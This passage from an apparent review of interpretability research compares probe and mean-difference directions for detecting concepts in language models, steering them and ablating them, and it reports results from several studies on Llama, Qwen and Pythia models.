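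Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce text that contains it. It scored 0.543 on steering, higher than either probe, and about the same as diffMean on detection. Adding a single direction can therefore steer a model better than diffMean's direction does.

In a reply to this benchmark, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute only the result for sparse autoencoders. These networks learn, without labels, to break activations into many directions, only a few of which are active on any one token. Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled Stack Exchange posts to work out which concept each direction stood for. Directions chosen this way steered nearly as well as LoRA finetuning, which had scored 0.615 in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

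Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retest diffMean or the trained probe, so their results don't change the gap between those two. DiffMean's lead over sparse autoencoders is now in doubt, but the new scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones because the new concepts were simpler. Prompting also did better on the new concepts than on the original ones.

### Steering towards rhetorical questions

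Yao and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B with the diffMean directions from their Twitter data. They gave the model 400 tweets that came before a question in the dataset, left out the original questions, and asked it to write one short follow-up question for each tweet. GPT-5.1 then rated each generated question from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical).

The ratings rose fairly steadily with the strength of steering. At a strength of 4.5, they reached about 7 in several of the seven layers tested. Steering had the most effect at layers 38, 43 and 45, and much less at layers 31 and 56. Tweets that had originally preceded a rhetorical question led to slightly higher ratings.

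This is good evidence that the later layers respond to the direction, but weaker evidence that they respond to rhetoric in particular. For example, δ may also contain some anger, and angry questions may well get high ratings. Yao and colleagues report no results for random directions or for the trained probes. The trained probes separated the Twitter questions better, but it is unknown whether they would also steer better.

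### A good separator that steered badly

*How Language Models Choose Sides* gives the clearest example of a direction whose ability to separate the classes doesn't match its ability to steer the model. The researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B obey the system instruction when the user contradicted it. They used four of their 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". Each setting produced 768 replies. They excluded broken replies from the score because the automatic checker could count them as obedient. In one setting, 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops, yet the checker counted 28% as obeying the system instruction.

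Without steering, the model obeyed the system instruction in 13.2% of the remaining replies. At layer 12, the covariance-corrected direction Σ⁻¹δ separated the outcomes best, but steering with it raised obedience only to 15.6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Steering with this direction also caused refusals and repetition.

The researchers got much better results with a different direction, which they made by training a logistic probe for each of the four conflicts and averaging the four probe directions. At a strength of 5, the average raised obedience to 39.5%, compared with 11% to 26% for the four separate directions. At a strength of 7, it raised obedience to 53.0%.

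Averaging may help because it keeps what the probes have in common. Suppose each direction has length one and is the sum of a shared part of length 0.5 and a part of its own, which is perpendicular to the shared part and to the other directions' own parts. If we average four of these directions and rescale the result to length one, the shared part has length 0.76. Steering at the same strength then moves the activations about 50% further along the shared part.

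Obedience exceeded 65% in six of the eight combinations of conflict and role, but barely changed in the other two. The checker also counted some disobedient replies as obedient. In one example, the system instruction was to use the present tense, but the steered model switched to the future, telling a user who wanted to save money that they "will not be able to" cook or go on holiday. The checker counted the reply as present tense because it contained no past-tense verbs.

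Σ⁻¹δ may have failed partly because it is nearly perpendicular to δ, which means a step along it hardly moves the activation along δ. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the logistic direction for all conflicts together is also nearly perpendicular to δ, and the average of four logistic directions still worked.

The results are evidence against choosing a steering direction by its accuracy, but they don't show that plain diffMean would have done better, because the researchers didn't steer with it. An obvious next test is to compute δ separately for each conflict and average those directions too.

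### When steering goes the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still fail in many cases. Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with diffMean directions for 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each direction came from 250 pairs of answers. For each behaviour, Braun then used 500 new questions to measure whether steering raised the model's preference for the answer that showed the behaviour over the one that didn't.

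On average, steering moved the model's preference in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions it moved the preference the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and at 50%, steering is no more reliable than chance.

Adding aδ raised the preference for two-thirds of the questions and lowered it for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the single linear readout that Belrose's theorems assume. With such a readout, adding aδ would change the reading by the same amount for every question. The later layers must therefore respond differently to the same vector depending on the text. Belrose's guarantee may still describe the average effect, but it doesn't hold for every question.

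Braun found two warning signs of unreliable steering, and a researcher can check for both beforehand. The first is low agreement within the training data, which Braun measured as the cosine similarity between δ and the difference in activations for each pair of answers. Behaviours whose differences pointed in scattered directions were harder to steer. The second is overlap between the two classes' scores along δ.

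Separation along a trained direction is a less useful sign. Even for behaviours that were hard to steer, linear discriminant analysis found a direction along which the two classes of training activations did not overlap. With 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each, it could have separated them even if the labels had been random.

### Detecting an error without correcting it

For some concepts, steering may not help even when a probe can read the signal. Liu tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's "overthinking" errors, which are wrong answers to medical questions that the model got right in most other attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is only slightly better than always guessing "other", which would be 66.7% accurate, though the difference is statistically reliable.

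Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 questions, including mean differences, probe directions and combinations of layers. None clearly improved the model's accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a programming mistake is unlikely. Across questions, the probe's confidence did not correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002).

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction is entangled with the computation the model needs to answer at all. By Liu's measure, about 88% of the direction coincides with a general contrast between correct and incorrect answers, and steering along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. A simpler explanation may also apply. Amplifying or reversing a signal that an answer is wrong gives the model no new information about which option is right.

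### Removing the direction

Jiang shows that ablating a probe's direction doesn't prove whether the model needed the concept, because removing one trained direction often leaves the concept in place. In the (y, y) example, deleting the first number disables the original probe, but a new probe can read y perfectly from the second. Many researchers still treat a large drop in performance after ablation as proof that the model needed the concept, and no drop as proof that it didn't.

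Jiang tested this on small models that had learned to track the parity of a string of bits (whether the count of ones so far is odd or even), the depth of nested brackets, and the result of a series of permutations. After removing one logistic direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Removing many directions usually hurt performance far more than removing one. Jiang trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or 100 directions had been removed. On parity and permutations, removing a single direction had reduced the models' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

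The diffMean direction is much better suited to ablation than a trained one. In the (y, y) example, δ is (1, 1), so removing it deletes both copies of y. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, removing the component along δ erases all the information a linear probe could use to detect a yes-or-no concept. For parity, which is a yes-or-no concept, Jiang removed an average of 66 to 100 trained directions per model, and in three of the five models a new probe still did clearly better than chance. Removing δ should have erased the linear information in one step, apart from sampling error.

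Ablating δ doesn't show conclusively whether the model depends on the concept. Performance could stay high because the model reads the concept non-linearly, or because later layers recompute it from other tokens. It could also fall because δ carries other information the model depends on. A useful control is to ablate random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along δ.

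Liu erased the overthinking signal by equalising the class means, and ran ten random erasures as a control. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy on the medical questions by 3.6 percentage points, whereas the random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use something along that direction, but it may not be overthinking, because most of the direction coincides with the general contrast between correct and incorrect answers.

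The layer where a concept is easiest to read may be the wrong place to intervene. When Jiang finetuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, to track bracket depth, probes were most accurate at the last layer (98.8%). Removing the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy most four layers earlier, by about 30 percentage points, though the drop varied a lot between training runs. A researcher who wants to steer should therefore choose the layer by testing how steering there changes the output, even if they have already used AUROC to choose one for detection.
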